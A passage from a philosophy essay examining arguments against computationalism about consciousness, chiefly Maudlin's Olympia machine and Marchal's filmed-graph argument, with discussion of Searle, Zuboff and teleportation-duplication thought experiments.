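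A chain runs from each float to a small block of wood, which jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara. Each copy stands frozen in the state that the program has reached at that step, with its head in the corresponding trough. If the float moves, it pulls out the block and the copy starts to run, while another chain stops the arm. One further copy is frozen in the state that follows the last step, and it starts when the arm reaches the end of the row. If we number the steps from 0 to N, there are N + 2 copies altogether. The parity run has steps 0 to 3, so it needs five:

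| Trough | Float held | Arm leaves trough | Copy of Klara frozen in | Tapes on which this copy takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | up | full | even | 8 |
| second | down | full | odd | 4 |
| third | up | empty | odd | 2 |
| fourth | up | full | even | 1 |
| end of row | no float | nothing to do | odd | none (it starts after the run) |

The numbers in the last column add up to fifteen, and the arm deals with the sixteenth tape, 1, 0, 1, 1, by itself.

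Now suppose the second trough is full, so that the tape is 1, 1, 1, 1. The arm reaches the first trough, whose float doesn't move, and leaves it full. At the second trough the latch opens and releases the float, which rises and pulls the block out of the second copy of Klara. The arm stops. This copy is in the odd state with its head in a full trough, so it empties the trough and enters the even state. At the third trough it reads 1, writes 1 and enters the odd state. At the fourth it reads 1, writes 0 and enters the even state. The tape ends up as 1, 0, 1, 0, which is correct. Without the floats and the copies, the arm would have written 1, 1, 0, 1.

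Maudlin calls this machine Olympia. He defines it as being in the odd state if either an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state or the arm is moving over a trough where the original run was in that state, here the second or third trough. Under this definition, Olympia follows the table on every tape. Maudlin holds that having a program is "nothing over and above" having these dispositions, so Olympia is running the program even when only the arm moves.

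The definition is arguably a patchwork, like the rock's state of "being in r2 or r4", but Olympia, unlike the rock, would produce the right output for all sixteen tapes. Chalmers suggests, without developing the idea, that the same kind of mechanism should produce every occurrence of a transition. This rule would exclude Olympia, because the arm's movement produces the change from odd to even on one tape and gears produce it on another. A computationalist could adopt the rule, but then the machine table would no longer determine which systems are conscious, because the table does not specify mechanisms.

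Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, gives a version that uses cells that switch on and off instead of troughs, and more simple arms instead of copies of Klara. If a cell is not in the expected state, it triggers another arm set up for that alternative, and so on for every further alternative. Four cells would need sixteen arms, and twenty cells more than a million. This machine closely resembles a giant table of prepared answers, and many people would deny for that reason alone that it runs the program. Maudlin's version is harder to dismiss because each of its spare parts is a machine that everyone agrees can run the program.

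### The contradiction

Imagine that the program is supposed to produce a toothache when it runs on a certain tape, and that the arm is set up for that tape.

1. Olympia follows the program's table on every tape, so when it runs on this tape, it is running the program.
2. By sufficiency, Olympia has a toothache during the run.
3. During the run, the arm moves, water flows and latches open. The floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and no gear turns in any copy of Klara.
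4. If we unhook all the chains and repeat the run on the same tape, exactly the same things happen.
5. By supervenience on activity, the unhooked machine has a toothache too.
6. The unhooked machine leaves every tape in the same condition, so it performs no nontrivial computation.
7. By necessity, the unhooked machine has no toothache.

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein generalizes the conflict by saying that consciousness supervenes on activity but computation supervenes on structure. He thinks a different theory of implementation removes the conflict.

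The reasoning is valid, so a computationalist has to reject one of the conditions or find a mistake in the description of the machine. Hardcastle in effect rejects necessity, since she allows that the bare arm would have the experience, although she would not call it a conscious system. Maudlin thinks that giving up necessity would "tear the guts out" of the idea that minds arise from complex computational structure, and he spends most of his effort on the other two options. A computationalist can say that the hooked and unhooked machines do not engage in the same activity, or can give up the supervenience thesis, as Marchal did, who reached the conflict using a film of a working circuit.

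### Pinball, metal strips and rusty chains

One might argue that the hooked and unhooked machines differ in their physical activity because they would have behaved differently on another tape. Maudlin replies that if we can count anything we like as physical activity, the supervenience thesis becomes empty. Even a dualist who believes in immaterial souls could accept it, by declaring that any change in the soul counts as a change in physical activity.

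He also gives an example in which the proposal seems plainly wrong. In a deterministic pinball machine, a ball that starts from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. Suppose we remove some pins that the ball never comes near. The ball still takes the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way, because it depends only on the pins the ball meets. Yet some counterfactuals have changed, since a ball that started differently might have hit one of the missing pins.

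The atoms in the unused pins are always in motion, as are those in Klara's motionless gears. Maudlin doesn't think this matters, because the example would work just as well in a world where matter was solid and completely inert.

Someone might still suspect that removing or disconnecting a vast clockwork would disturb the arm. Maudlin therefore offers two cases in which the change is as slight as possible.

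In the *argument by addition*, we run Olympia once with everything connected, reset it, hang a thin strip of metal between the frozen gear teeth of every copy of Klara, and then run it again. If a float ever pulled out one of the wooden blocks, the gears would close on the metal and jam, so Olympia can no longer follow the table on other tapes. According to the computationalist, the second run therefore involves no toothache. But the strips exert no force on any part of the machine during that run, so it is hard to see how they could have ended a pain.

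In the *argument by subtraction*, we run Olympia over and over while the chains slowly rust. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled on them. Nothing else in the machine changes at that point, but the computationalist has to say that from then on the arm's journey produces no pain.

In the parity machine, the loss can be gradual. Suppose the chains at the four troughs weaken one after another. Olympia would handle sixteen tapes correctly at first, then eight, four, two and finally one. The conflict remains whether a computationalist says that the pain fades as the program breaks down or that it stops at some stage along the way. The run on the original tape is physically the same throughout, so any change in the experience would occur without a change in physical activity.

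These cases make it very difficult to maintain that the activity differs between the runs. There is still a physical difference, since the strip is present on one run and absent on the other, and a rusty chain is physically unlike a sound one. A computationalist can therefore still hold that consciousness supervenes on the whole physical state, rather than on activity alone. Maudlin anticipates this reply and answers that we would still have no idea how an isolated strip of metal could make the difference between pain and no pain.

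### Two recordings of the same brain

Maudlin then argues that abandoning the supervenience thesis would put computationalists at odds with brain science. Suppose that a future electroencephalograph can record the firing of every neuron. Researchers record the same brain during two periods and find the same neurons firing at exactly the same rates and in the same pattern. They conclude that the person had the same experience both times. But between the two periods, somebody cut a synapse that played no part in the activity either time. The cut changes what the brain would have done under other conditions. Maudlin says the computationalist must therefore allow that the experience might have been different, and even that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

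Most people will side with the researchers. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, presents as a current challenge the same intuition that consciousness should depend on what a brain actually does, not on what it might have done in other circumstances.

But the brain case is weaker than Olympia in that it shows only that computationalism allows a strange possibility, whereas Olympia leads to a contradiction. A brain that has lost a single synapse still performs an immensely complicated computation, and if one program is sufficient for an experience, it does not follow that no other program is. Maudlin himself accepts that infinitely many programs would do. A computationalist can therefore say that the cut makes no difference, because both brains run programs that are sufficient for the same experience. The contradiction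 arises only if we keep cutting until what remains is trivial, and in a real brain we would run out of idle parts long before that.

Maudlin also thinks that computationalists who reject his intuitions undermine one of their own favourite arguments. They often ask us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices, and say that it surely could not matter which of the two carries the impulses. Maudlin thinks they are appealing to supervenience, because they suggest that only the pattern of electrical activity matters. He asks how anyone can be confident that replacing nerve fibres with copper wires is harmless if a strip of metal that touches nothing can abolish a toothache.

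Computationalists have a principled reason for treating the silicon neuron and the metal strip differently. A silicon neuron that responds to every possible input as the original would have done preserves the counterfactuals as well as the activity, whereas the metal strip preserves only the activity. But computationalists can no longer defend the silicon case by saying that the firing pattern is obviously all that matters.

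### Silicon, water and the level that goes too far

Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Olympia being made of odd materials. He rejects arguments that do rely on odd materials, which he calls the "ploy of funny instantiation". He finds it a complete mystery how pulses of water in pipes could cause a toothache, but he also finds it a complete mystery how impulses in neurons could.

He takes the same view of speed. Suppose a machine runs one step of its program every thousand years and spends the other 999 in widely scattered pieces. If sufficiency is true, there is an experience that takes billions of years to complete. He finds this very odd, but he cannot turn the oddness into an objection.

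Maudlin objects to one particular step away from the brain. Starting from patterns of firing neurons, we can ignore the organic chemistry and say that only the pattern of electrical activity matters, in which case a silicon brain could be conscious. We can go further, ignore electricity too, and require only the same pattern of causes and effects, with tanks sending pulses of water to other tanks. Maudlin has no argument for or against either view. Olympia is not equivalent to a brain at either level, because on the relevant run the parts that correspond to most of the program's structure send nothing to each other.

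Computationalism also drops the requirement that a causal process connect the parts, and asks only that one part *would* have affected another if conditions had been different. An intact chain hanging slack between a float and a block therefore carries information about the water level, because the float would have pulled it if the level had been different. A rusty chain hanging equally slack carries none, even though no physical process runs along either chain. Maudlin argues that at this point the theory has become too abstract to capture experience.

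### Searle's room and Zuboff's scattered brain

Maudlin says he has reached the conclusion Searle was aiming for, but he thinks Searle's own argument fails. *Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle 1980) claims that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for shuffling cards with Chinese characters on them. The man carries out the program but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the program does not produce understanding.

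Maudlin changes Searle's Chinese room to a "toothache room", in which the man's card-shuffling runs the program for a toothache. No computationalist expects the man's tooth to start hurting. If computationalism is right, the shuffling gives rise to an experience separate from the man's own, which depends on his neurons. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher compared the situation to multiple personalities in one body, and Marvin Minsky expected each of the two minds to have its own experiences, possibly on different time scales. So Searle has shown at most that *the man* doesn't understand Chinese. Maudlin's argument avoids this reply because no person is inside Olympia and the argument doesn't depend on anyone reporting what they do or don't feel.

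The other case Maudlin discusses in detail is Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, about a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath, where a machine can induce any pattern of firing and so, they believe, any experience. As Maudlin recounts it, the connections between the neurons are later stretched and then cut, and "impulse cartridges" stimulate each neuron at the moment when it would have received a signal. Finally the neurons are scattered across the universe, all still firing on schedule. If experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, the young man should still be enjoying himself. Zuboff finds this absurd and concludes that the state of a nervous system does not determine what somebody experiences.

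A computationalist can reply that the scattered neurons no longer run the program, because their firings no longer depend on one another. When neuron A made neuron B fire, B would not have fired if A had not. Once a cartridge makes B fire on schedule, B would fire even if A did not. Maudlin agrees, and he adds that Zuboff's story could even support computationalism, since it shows that a bare list of firings leaves out something important.

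That answer does not work for Olympia, which has all the right counterfactuals. Maudlin reverses Zuboff's case, which kept the activity but destroyed the connections that made the counterfactuals true. He keeps the counterfactuals and removes nearly all of the activity that would normally go with them. He concludes that an account of the brain must include both the counterfactual connections between its parts and the causal processes that actually link them.

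### Intelligence and understanding

A computationalist might give up computationalism about experience but keep it for the rest of the mind. Toothaches happen at particular times, but intelligence and understanding seem more like abilities. Whether I am intelligent now depends on what I could do, so it would not be surprising if it depended on idle parts of my brain. The metal strips do change what Olympia could do. So perhaps computers will never feel anything but will still think and mean what they say.

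Maudlin doubts that this will work, because people exercise abilities in particular acts. If having a certain program is enough for being intelligent, then solving a problem by running the program should be enough for solving it intelligently. We can build an Olympia that solves one particular problem by the movement of its arm alone. It would solve the problem intelligently with the strips out of the way, but unintelligently, by the same movements, if we slid the strips into place and ran it again. A version that produces sentences would utter the same ones on both runs but mean them only on the first.

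This part of the argument is less persuasive than the part about pain. We often judge a single performance by what the performer could have done. If a student writes out a flawless proof but cannot prove something slightly different when asked, her teacher will conclude that she memorized the first proof without understanding it. Here the counterfactual seems to bear directly on whether the original performance showed understanding. We don't similarly determine whether somebody was in pain at noon by asking how they would have felt if circumstances had been different.

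Maudlin could reply that the teacher's follow-up question only helps to reveal whether the student recalled the proof or worked it out, which are different processes in the student's head. In Olympia, the same process takes place with and without the strips. He relies on the same idea when he argues that computationalists betray functionalism, which is concerned with the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Computationalists have to care about the frozen copies of Klara, but a functionalist who cares about causes should ignore them because they play no part in producing anything on the run in question.

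(He grants in a footnote that in one legitimate sense, intelligence and understanding presuppose consciousness. In that sense they would fall with it, and the further argument would be unnecessary.)

### What computation might still contribute

Maudlin argues that having the right computational structure is not sufficient for consciousness, but he leaves open whether it is necessary for consciousness or intelligence. If it is necessary, he thinks there must be a further condition, which is that the physical activity itself directly supports the counterfactuals. A brain meets both conditions, because the neurons that are active are largely the ones that would have responded to a different input. Olympia meets the first without the second by adding an enormous amount of spare machinery.

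He compares the result to a film in which each frozen copy of Klara is a single frame, showing one moment of Klara's operation. As the arm passes along the row and opens one latch after another, each copy briefly becomes the part that would take over, and the succession looks like Klara at work. He objects that computationalism provides no way to distinguish this from Klara actually working.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, still treat Olympia as an objection that a computational theory must answer, and they answer it with a condition much like the one Maudlin proposed. Under this condition, a counterfactual counts towards consciousness only if the component that supports it is also active in producing the system's present state. They give the armature as an example of an idle component, but in Maudlin's machine the armature moves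 and the copies of Klara are idle. With that error corrected, the condition excludes Olympia. It also gives up sufficiency as Maudlin stated it, because two machines can satisfy the same table while the parts that support its unused lines are active in one and motionless in the other.

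## Marchal's filmed graph: the case for giving up parallelism

Maudlin starts with a program for a toothache and asks what sort of machine could run it, whereas Marchal starts with a patient who has to make a decision. In the version Standish (2018) gives in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, you have terminal brain cancer, and your doctor offers to replace your brain with a computer programmed from the strengths of the connections between your neurons. If you don't trust that, she offers to simulate every atom in your brain, and if you still hesitate, every elementary particle. Anyone who would accept one of these offers is a computationalist in Marchal's sense.

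### Three assumptions

Marchal calls this the "yes doctor" hypothesis. It says that at some level of description, which he calls the *substitution level*, digital parts could do the work of all my own parts without my noticing any change in my experience. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, he compares this to replacing parts of a book. Replacing chapter 4 of a Proust novel with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* spoils the novel, but replacing each letter with another copy of the same letter leaves it unchanged.

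The hypothesis is only that a suitable level exists. Marchal argues that nobody could know for certain which level it is, so the patient has to bet. The parts that need replacing may extend beyond the skull. If experience depended on the whole Milky Way, Marchal would count the Milky Way as part of the patient's "generalised brain". The hypothesis is therefore compatible with minds depending on bodies and surroundings. Someone who rejects it has to hold that at least one part that matters could not be replaced by any program, however fine the detail.

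Marchal also assumes Church's thesis (often called the Church-Turing thesis), according to which a universal machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can compute. All universal machines can therefore do the same computations, though at different speeds, and each can imitate any other exactly.

The logician Stephen Kleene at first thought he could refute Church's thesis. Suppose we list all the computable functions as f₀, f₁, f₂, …, and define a function g whose value for any number n is fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone with the list could compute g, so g should be on it, say as number k. But then g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which would make 0 equal to 1. Kleene came to see that the list must include programs that never stop on some inputs. To compute g(k), the machine first has to compute g(k), so it runs forever, g(k) has no value, and there is no contradiction. Marchal concludes that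 computation is absolute, meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular machine or programming language.

Marchal's remaining assumption is arithmetical realism, the view that statements such as "1 + 1 = 2" or "this program will eventually stop" are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks or what the physical universe contains. This is much weaker than the claim that only numbers exist, which he doesn't assume. Some philosophers regard mathematics as a set of conventions, but Marchal replies that the Pythagoreans hid the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and he asks why anyone would hide a convention. A conventionalist can answer that people who choose some rules may still dislike what follows from them. The filmed-graph argument needs arithmetical realism only at the end, when Marchal has to say what experience depends on, if not on physical activity.

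He doesn't defend any of these assumptions. He adopts them as a working hypothesis and looks for their consequences.

### A dream between two glass plates

Marchal presented the argument in Toulouse in 1988 as *l'argument du graphe filmé*, where "graph" means a network. Versions of it differ. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, he says he is "no longer satisfied" with his own presentation and that Maudlin's is in some respects better. He later set the argument out in stages on an internet discussion group.

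Marchal (2008) presents that version in *MGA 2*. He imagines a woman called Alice who already has an artificial brain made of NOR gates connected by wires. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0, and engineers can build any logic circuit from such gates. Alice is asleep and dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chooses a dream so that he can leave the world out of the story, since a dreamer has almost no input from it or output to it.

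Standish doubts that we can treat a dream as a program without input, because a dreaming brain also processes random noise that arises within it. But Marchal could include a record of the noise in the circuit. He says similarly that if Alice were awake, we would have to add the relevant part of her surroundings to her generalised brain, which would make the story longer without changing the argument.

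He then changes the hardware while keeping the computation the same. The positions of the gates don't matter, so he flattens the network onto a plane. Some wires now cross, and he leaves it as an exercise to show that gates can replace a crossing. One solution uses a small circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. To swap signals a and b, one copy of this circuit compares them and outputs c. A second copy compares a with c, which gives b, and a third compares b with c, which gives a. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, then c is 0. The second copy outputs 0 because a and c differ, and the third outputs 1 because b and c match.

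Next he replaces the electric wires with laser beams and puts the flat network and a liquid crystal between two glass plates. When light falls on the line between two gates, the crystal sends a beam of the right colour along that line in the right direction.

Someone who thinks experience depends on the brain's electric fields will object to these changes. But if a program could reproduce the fields, Marchal could start with a circuit that simulates them and flatten that circuit instead. If no program could reproduce them, the objector is refusing the doctor's offer at every level and has already given up computationalism.

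Marchal saves the state of the network at the start of the dream so that he can run the same dream repeatedly. Computationalism implies that Alice has the dream on each run, and according to parallelism the dream depends on what is happening between the plates at the time. Marchal then films one of the runs with a high-resolution camera.

Members of the discussion group questioned whether a film could capture everything relevant. Telmo Menezes suggested that Alice's consciousness might depend on the state of the entire universe, which no film inside that universe could record. Quentin Anciaux replied that a computation involves only a finite amount of information, so a process that depended on an infinite universe wouldn't be a computation. Replying to Marchal (2008) in *MGA 3*, Brent Meeker thought the problem came from dividing a process into static moments and assuming that they preserve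 everything needed for time. A complete list of a digital computer's states does preserve every step, but it leaves out how each step brings about the next.

### Projecting the film

In an earlier stage of Marchal's story, Alice's gates fail during a mathematics exam, but particles from a distant cosmic explosion happen to hit the neighbouring gates at exactly the right moments. She gives the same answers as she would have with a working brain. The film removes the need for luck. When gates in the network break, Marchal projects the film onto the network at the right size and speed, so that light falls on each line just when the original beam would have lit it.

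Suppose that gate A normally sends a signal to gate B. The role of the film changes as more gates fail:

| Gates that work | What lights the line from A to B | What lights the line leaving B |
|---|---|---|
| all | gate A | gate B, in response to A |
| all except A | the film | gate B, in response to the film |
| none | the film | the film |

Marchal thinks anyone who accepts both computationalism and parallelism must say that Alice keeps dreaming in all three cases. His first reason is that gates have no intelligence, a principle he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Gate B responds only to the signal it receives, whatever the source, so it responds to the film as it would have responded to gate A. His second reason is that, under parallelism, the experience should be the same if the same lines light up at the same times.

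But parallelism implies this only if the physical activity is the same. In Maudlin's Olympia, unhooking the slack chains left every movement and every push unchanged. In the filmed graph, a projector does work that the gates used to do. Standish describes the process as physically identical "at the state level", but the causal relations differ. Someone who counts causes as part of physical activity can say that the activity changed as soon as the first gate failed, and parallelism then implies nothing about whether the dream continues.

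Marchal could reply that anyone who says yes to the doctor has agreed to ignore what happens below the substitution level. This reply works for the material of the wires, but the circuit diagram describes the connections between gates, so those connections are not below that level.

*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) rejects the claim that activity alone matters. Its example is a heap of switches joined by tangled wires, many of which carry unrelated signals. The activity of the switches reveals little about which computation the heap performs. The activity in the wires would reveal more, but only because it would help us trace which switch affects which. The paper allows that a computer may still perform a computation sufficient for consciousness even if it "derails" on the wrong input, but holds that a system that merely replays a movie, without checking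 at each step whether it has gone off course, performs no interesting computation and isn't conscious. On this view, Alice's dream ends somewhere between the first broken gate and the last.

Kory Heath used Conway's Game of Life to show how hard it is to draw a line between computing a conscious creature and replaying a recording of one. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick, according to a rule about the states of their neighbours. Suppose a huge grid contains conscious creatures, and we store the state of every cell at every tick. We can then replay the run by copying the stored states back into the grid, without applying the rule. Heath thought a computationalist would deny that the replayed creatures were conscious. But we could also apply the rule to half the cells and copy the rest, so that a creature's brain was half computed and half replayed. Heath asked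 what we should say about that creature.

Meeker saw no relevant difference between the computed cells and the copied ones, because even in an ordinary run the computer's processor switches every cell on and off, and neighbouring cells don't physically act on each other. That is true, but the processor has to read the neighbouring cells to apply the rule, whereas it can copy a stored state without reading them. A change in one cell can therefore affect the next only if the rule is being applied. This explains why a computationalist might treat the two kinds of cell differently, though it doesn't settle how much of a brain has to be computed.

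### Taking the film apart

Once every gate has failed, the glass plate has no effect on anything else, so Standish removes it, leaving only the film and the projector. But until this point, the dream was supposed to depend on the activity in the plate. It may still depend on that activity even though the activity affects nothing outside the plate. A sleeper's brain, as Marchal describes it, has no output either, and nobody would infer that her dream could continue without it.

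In *MGA 3*, Marchal supports removals of this kind with a general principle. If a system does what it is supposed to do over some range of activity both before and after a change, the change makes no difference to what it does over that range. Suppose Claude buys a computer with 1,000 processors, finds that he only uses 990, and throws the other ten away. Similarly, if Alice will never use neurons X, Y and Z during her exam, a surgeon can remove them without affecting her experience of it.

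Marchal applies the principle to the screen on which the film appears. If we cut a hole in the screen, the picture around the hole doesn't change, including the beams of light that lead to and from its edge. We can enlarge the hole until there is no screen. He then makes the same argument about the film. A hole in any part of the film leaves a gap in the picture, but everything around the gap stays the same. He concludes that we can remove the entire film, and asks whether Alice's dream depends on the projection of an empty movie.

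The processors that Claude threw away were idle, but every part of the film was producing some of the picture. Removing one part leaves the others unchanged, just as any singer in a choir can stop without affecting the notes the others sing. But if they all stop, there is no song. Marchal's principle would justify removing the whole film only if all that mattered at each stage was that the remaining parts stayed the same. Someone who thinks the dream depends on the whole picture has no reason to accept that.

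Marchal calls his other argument "perhaps simpler". On an imaginary planet, people watch films from trains. The frames stand beside the track, each with its own lamp, and the train passes them at the usual 24 frames a second. A film of Alice's dreaming brain is still that film if nobody watches it, so the train can be empty. An empty train contributes nothing, so it can be removed, which leaves a row of lit pictures. Marchal thinks the lamps aren't needed either. Alice's dream would then depend on something completely inert, which contradicts the idea that it depends on physical activity.

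Standish reaches a similar result with the projector. He turns off the lamp, since nothing depends on its light any more, leaving only a moving strip of film. Motion is relative, so a film moving past a stationary observer is physically equivalent to an observer moving past a stationary film. Alice would then be conscious if and only if somebody was moving past the film, which is absurd.

Relative motion leads to this result only because Standish has already removed everything else. All observers agree that a film running through a lit projector moves relative to the lamp, and that ions move through the membranes of a living brain. A believer in parallelism can therefore say that experience depends on changes within a system, and that the relevant changes ended when the lamp went out. They would still have to accept that a lit film dreams, but not that a row of pictures does.

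Abram Demski saw another problem with the row of pictures. The frames no longer come one after another in time, so something else has to make one of them "next", and every definition he tried seemed arbitrary. Marchal agreed that this was a difficulty for materialists. When Demski brought up relativity, Marchal admitted "a little weakness" in the argument, because he had meant to assume only computationalism and materialism. He added that denying relativity to rescue materialism would be ad hoc.

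### Where the film came from

Meeker was willing to say that the projected film is conscious. He saw no reason why the pattern on it, though a copy, should not keep the meaning it got from Alice's life, including whatever she knew about mushrooms and caterpillars. Jason Resch disagreed, arguing that a recording can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, whereas the values in a running program get their meaning from the program's rules. Stathis Papaioannou replied that an alien could also interpret an English sentence in infinitely many ways, and that the parts of a system can have meaning for one another however an outsider interprets them.

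Standish thinks Marchal's argument appears to fail when we consider where the film came from. The film exists only because the original computation took place, and playing it doesn't change the experience Alice had then. On this account, the film shows a dream that has already happened and doesn't produce another.

According to Standish, Marchal answers that the thesis he is attacking concerns a particular time and place. If Alice dreamed on Monday and we play the film on Friday, parallelism implies that any experience on Friday depends on what is happening on Friday. Saying that Friday's experience occurs only because of Monday's computation makes it depend on the past. Someone who says instead that the only experience took place on Monday has to explain why the same pattern of activity did not produce one on Friday, perhaps by pointing to different causes.

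The version with the cosmic explosion shows why inheritance can't save parallelism. The particles make the gates light up in the same pattern as the film would, but they are not a copy of anything Alice has done. If only the film inherits an experience, two processes with the same pattern of activity differ in experience because of their histories. A thought's meaning may well depend on history, but Maudlin's example of a newly created replica suggests that what it is like to have the thought might not.

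### Strangeness and contradiction

Papaioannou asked whether saying that a replay is conscious would conflict with any observation or lead to a logical contradiction. The question is awkward for Marchal because he warns in his 2004 paper that we must not confuse a contradiction with "just some amount of weirdness".

According to the "yes doctor" hypothesis, the right computation is enough to preserve my experience. This leaves open whether other things have experiences too, so a conscious film doesn't contradict it. To get a contradiction, we also need the premise that only computations are conscious, which plays the same role as Maudlin's necessity condition. Marchal does say that the film computes nothing, because its parts don't affect one another. It is only an ordered record of states, a description of a computation. But if he relies on this, the argument could stop as soon as the last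 gate breaks, and the holes and the trains would be unnecessary.

Marchal rejects one reason for denying that the film is conscious, namely that it couldn't have responded to different circumstances. We could supply the missing counterfactuals without adding any activity by attaching idle machinery to the film, as Maudlin does with Olympia's arm. So someone who thinks that activity alone determines whether a system is conscious can't say that the film is unconscious because it lacks counterfactuals.

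The 2004 version comes closer to a strict contradiction. Marchal claims that we can reduce the physical activity in any conscious computation as far as we like, and to nothing in the case of a dream without input or output. We can then restore the counterfactuals by adding inactive parts. Suppose we do this for two programs, one for a dream about a caterpillar and the other for a nightmare. Computationalism implies that the two machines have different experiences, which contradicts parallelism's implication that they have the same experience, if any, because both are completely still.

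This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about films, but it does require a machine that computes without doing anything. Maudlin's Olympia isn't such a machine. Its arm has to move and its water has to flow, because Maudlin requires every change of state to be a real physical event. A computationalist can make the same requirement and deny that a motionless machine dreams. This reply doesn't work against Maudlin's version of the argument, which is stronger because it derives its contradiction from a machine with a small amount of activity rather than none.

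### What takes the place of parallelism

If the argument works, it shows only that computationalism and parallelism can't both be true. Marchal accepts that a convinced materialist may read his work as a refutation of computationalism, as Maudlin would. He points out that this would be uncomfortable for most materialists, since they rely on computationalism. He keeps his own opinion private. He keeps computationalism in the argument because it is the hypothesis whose consequences he set out to study, and he thinks those consequences include testable predictions about physics.

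He also thinks Maudlin overlooked that the argument doesn't depend on the substitution level, so a computationalist can't escape it by asking for a more detailed copy of the brain. If a simulation of every atom is a computation, we can rearrange it, film it and replay it like any other.

Marchal describes his replacement for parallelism by moving a pair of brackets. The parallelist links [the pain I feel] at a certain place and time to [a machine state] at the same place and time. Marchal links [the pain I feel at that place and time] to a type of computation, or to a "sheaf" (bundle) of computations. The place and time are now part of what the person experiences, rather than the location of the experience itself.

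A type of computation is an abstract object. The table for running parity and the tape 1, 0, 1, 1 together determine the result 1, 1, 0, 1, just as 3 times 4 determines 12. According to arithmetical realism, this is so even if nobody builds the machine. The same table determines the result for 1, 1, 1, 1 and for every other tape. On Marchal's view, the counterfactuals therefore belong to the computation itself, and no idle machinery has to make them true. If a chain in Olympia rusts, one piece of hardware stops implementing the computation, but the computation and the experience that belongs to it are unaffected.

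Standish gives a simple case in which a machine's sequence of states isn't enough to identify the computation. One program applies AND to two stored digits, and another applies OR. If the digits are equal, both programs produce that digit and go through the same states. They differ only in what they would have done with unequal digits. On Standish's account, parallelism requires the two runs to have the same experience. Under his version of Marchal's alternative, programs with the same counterfactuals have the same experience, but these two programs have different counterfactuals, so their experiences may or may not be the same.

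A brain still has a role, but it doesn't produce experience. In *MGA 3*, Marchal says the brain makes a consciousness more likely to show itself in the history we share with it. A film can do this too, because doctors could use an intact film to rebuild Alice's brain if it broke down completely. A hole in the film would therefore be worse for her than a hole in the screen. Playing the film would even reduce her chances slightly, because the projector scratches it.

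Marchal moves quickly from the claim that experience doesn't depend on physical activity to the claim that it depends on nothing physical. The two motionless machines in the example above have the same activity, but their parts are arranged differently, and someone could hold that experience depends on that arrangement too. Marchal also has to account for the evidence that made parallelism attractive, such as the flashes that Penfield's patients saw. If a flash belongs to a timeless type of computation, why does it appear reliably when a surgeon switches on the current? Marchal can't say that the brain's activity produces the experience, so he has to derive the regularity from facts about computations.

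## From computations to physics: what Marchal derives

Marchal has to derive the regularities of experience from computations. He has to explain, for example, why people see flashes when a surgeon applies an electric current, and why they see a stable world in which dropped pencils fall.

The argument in Marchal's 2004 paper has eight steps, and only the last uses the filmed graph. In the first seven, he works out what a computationalist should expect to experience after being copied. He concludes that if computationalism is true, the laws of physics must follow from facts about computations.

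### Teleportation, delay and duplication

Step one restates the "yes doctor" hypothesis. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller at or below his substitution level, destroys his body and sends the data by radio to Helsinki, where another machine builds a new body from local materials. Anyone who could survive with a digital brain should survive this too.

In step two, the machine in Helsinki waits a year before it builds the body. Marchal uses this case to define two points of view. The *first-person* view is the contents of a diary that the traveller carries, which the machines destroy and rebuild with him. The *third-person* view is the contents of a diary that an outside observer keeps. Only the observer's diary mentions the delay, because the booth in Helsinki has no windows and the traveller steps out with the same memories he would have had if the machine had worked at once.

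In step three, the data go to Washington and Moscow, and a booth in each city builds a copy. An outside observer can predict everything that will happen, and so can the traveller if he describes himself from the outside. But he can't predict which city he will write in his diary when he leaves the booth. One copy will write "Washington" and the other "Moscow", and neither will write "both". Each copy can learn that he has a double, but only as he might learn that he has a twin. Marchal calls the traveller's inability to predict his diary entry *first-person indeterminacy*. It arises even though nothing in the set-up is random and the traveller knows all the facts about it before he leaves.

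The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics leads to a similar uncertainty. According to this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, and an observer in each branch sees one result. Marchal suggests that quantum uncertainty is a special case of the uncertainty he describes.

### How likely is Moscow?

Marchal gives each city a probability of one half because swapping the cities would make no difference to the traveller. He says he does this only to simplify the presentation, and that some looser measure of credibility would also work. But he thinks betting and frequencies both support the figure. If each copy goes back and repeats the experiment until there have been ten rounds, there will be 1,024 diaries. Of these, 672 will contain the word "Moscow" four, five or six times, and only one will contain it ten times. If a group travels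 together, the people in each copy of the group can settle their bets with one another, so the uncertainty looks to them like ordinary chance.

Counting diaries supports one half only if every diary has equal weight, which is the point at issue. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* describes an alternative in which each type of conscious observation has its own weight. It also gives a case in which treating the possible observations as equally likely conflicts with standard quantum mechanics. An observer will see either A or B, and the quantum state has three equal components, two of which go with A and one with B. The Born rule, which physicists use to get probabilities from quantum states, makes A twice as likely as B, and experiments support the rule.

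So having two possible futures doesn't by itself mean that the traveller should give each a probability of one half. The symmetry between the copies is a better reason to do so, since both are made from the same data by the same process. But that reason doesn't apply to futures that differ in relevant ways, as most of those later in the argument do.

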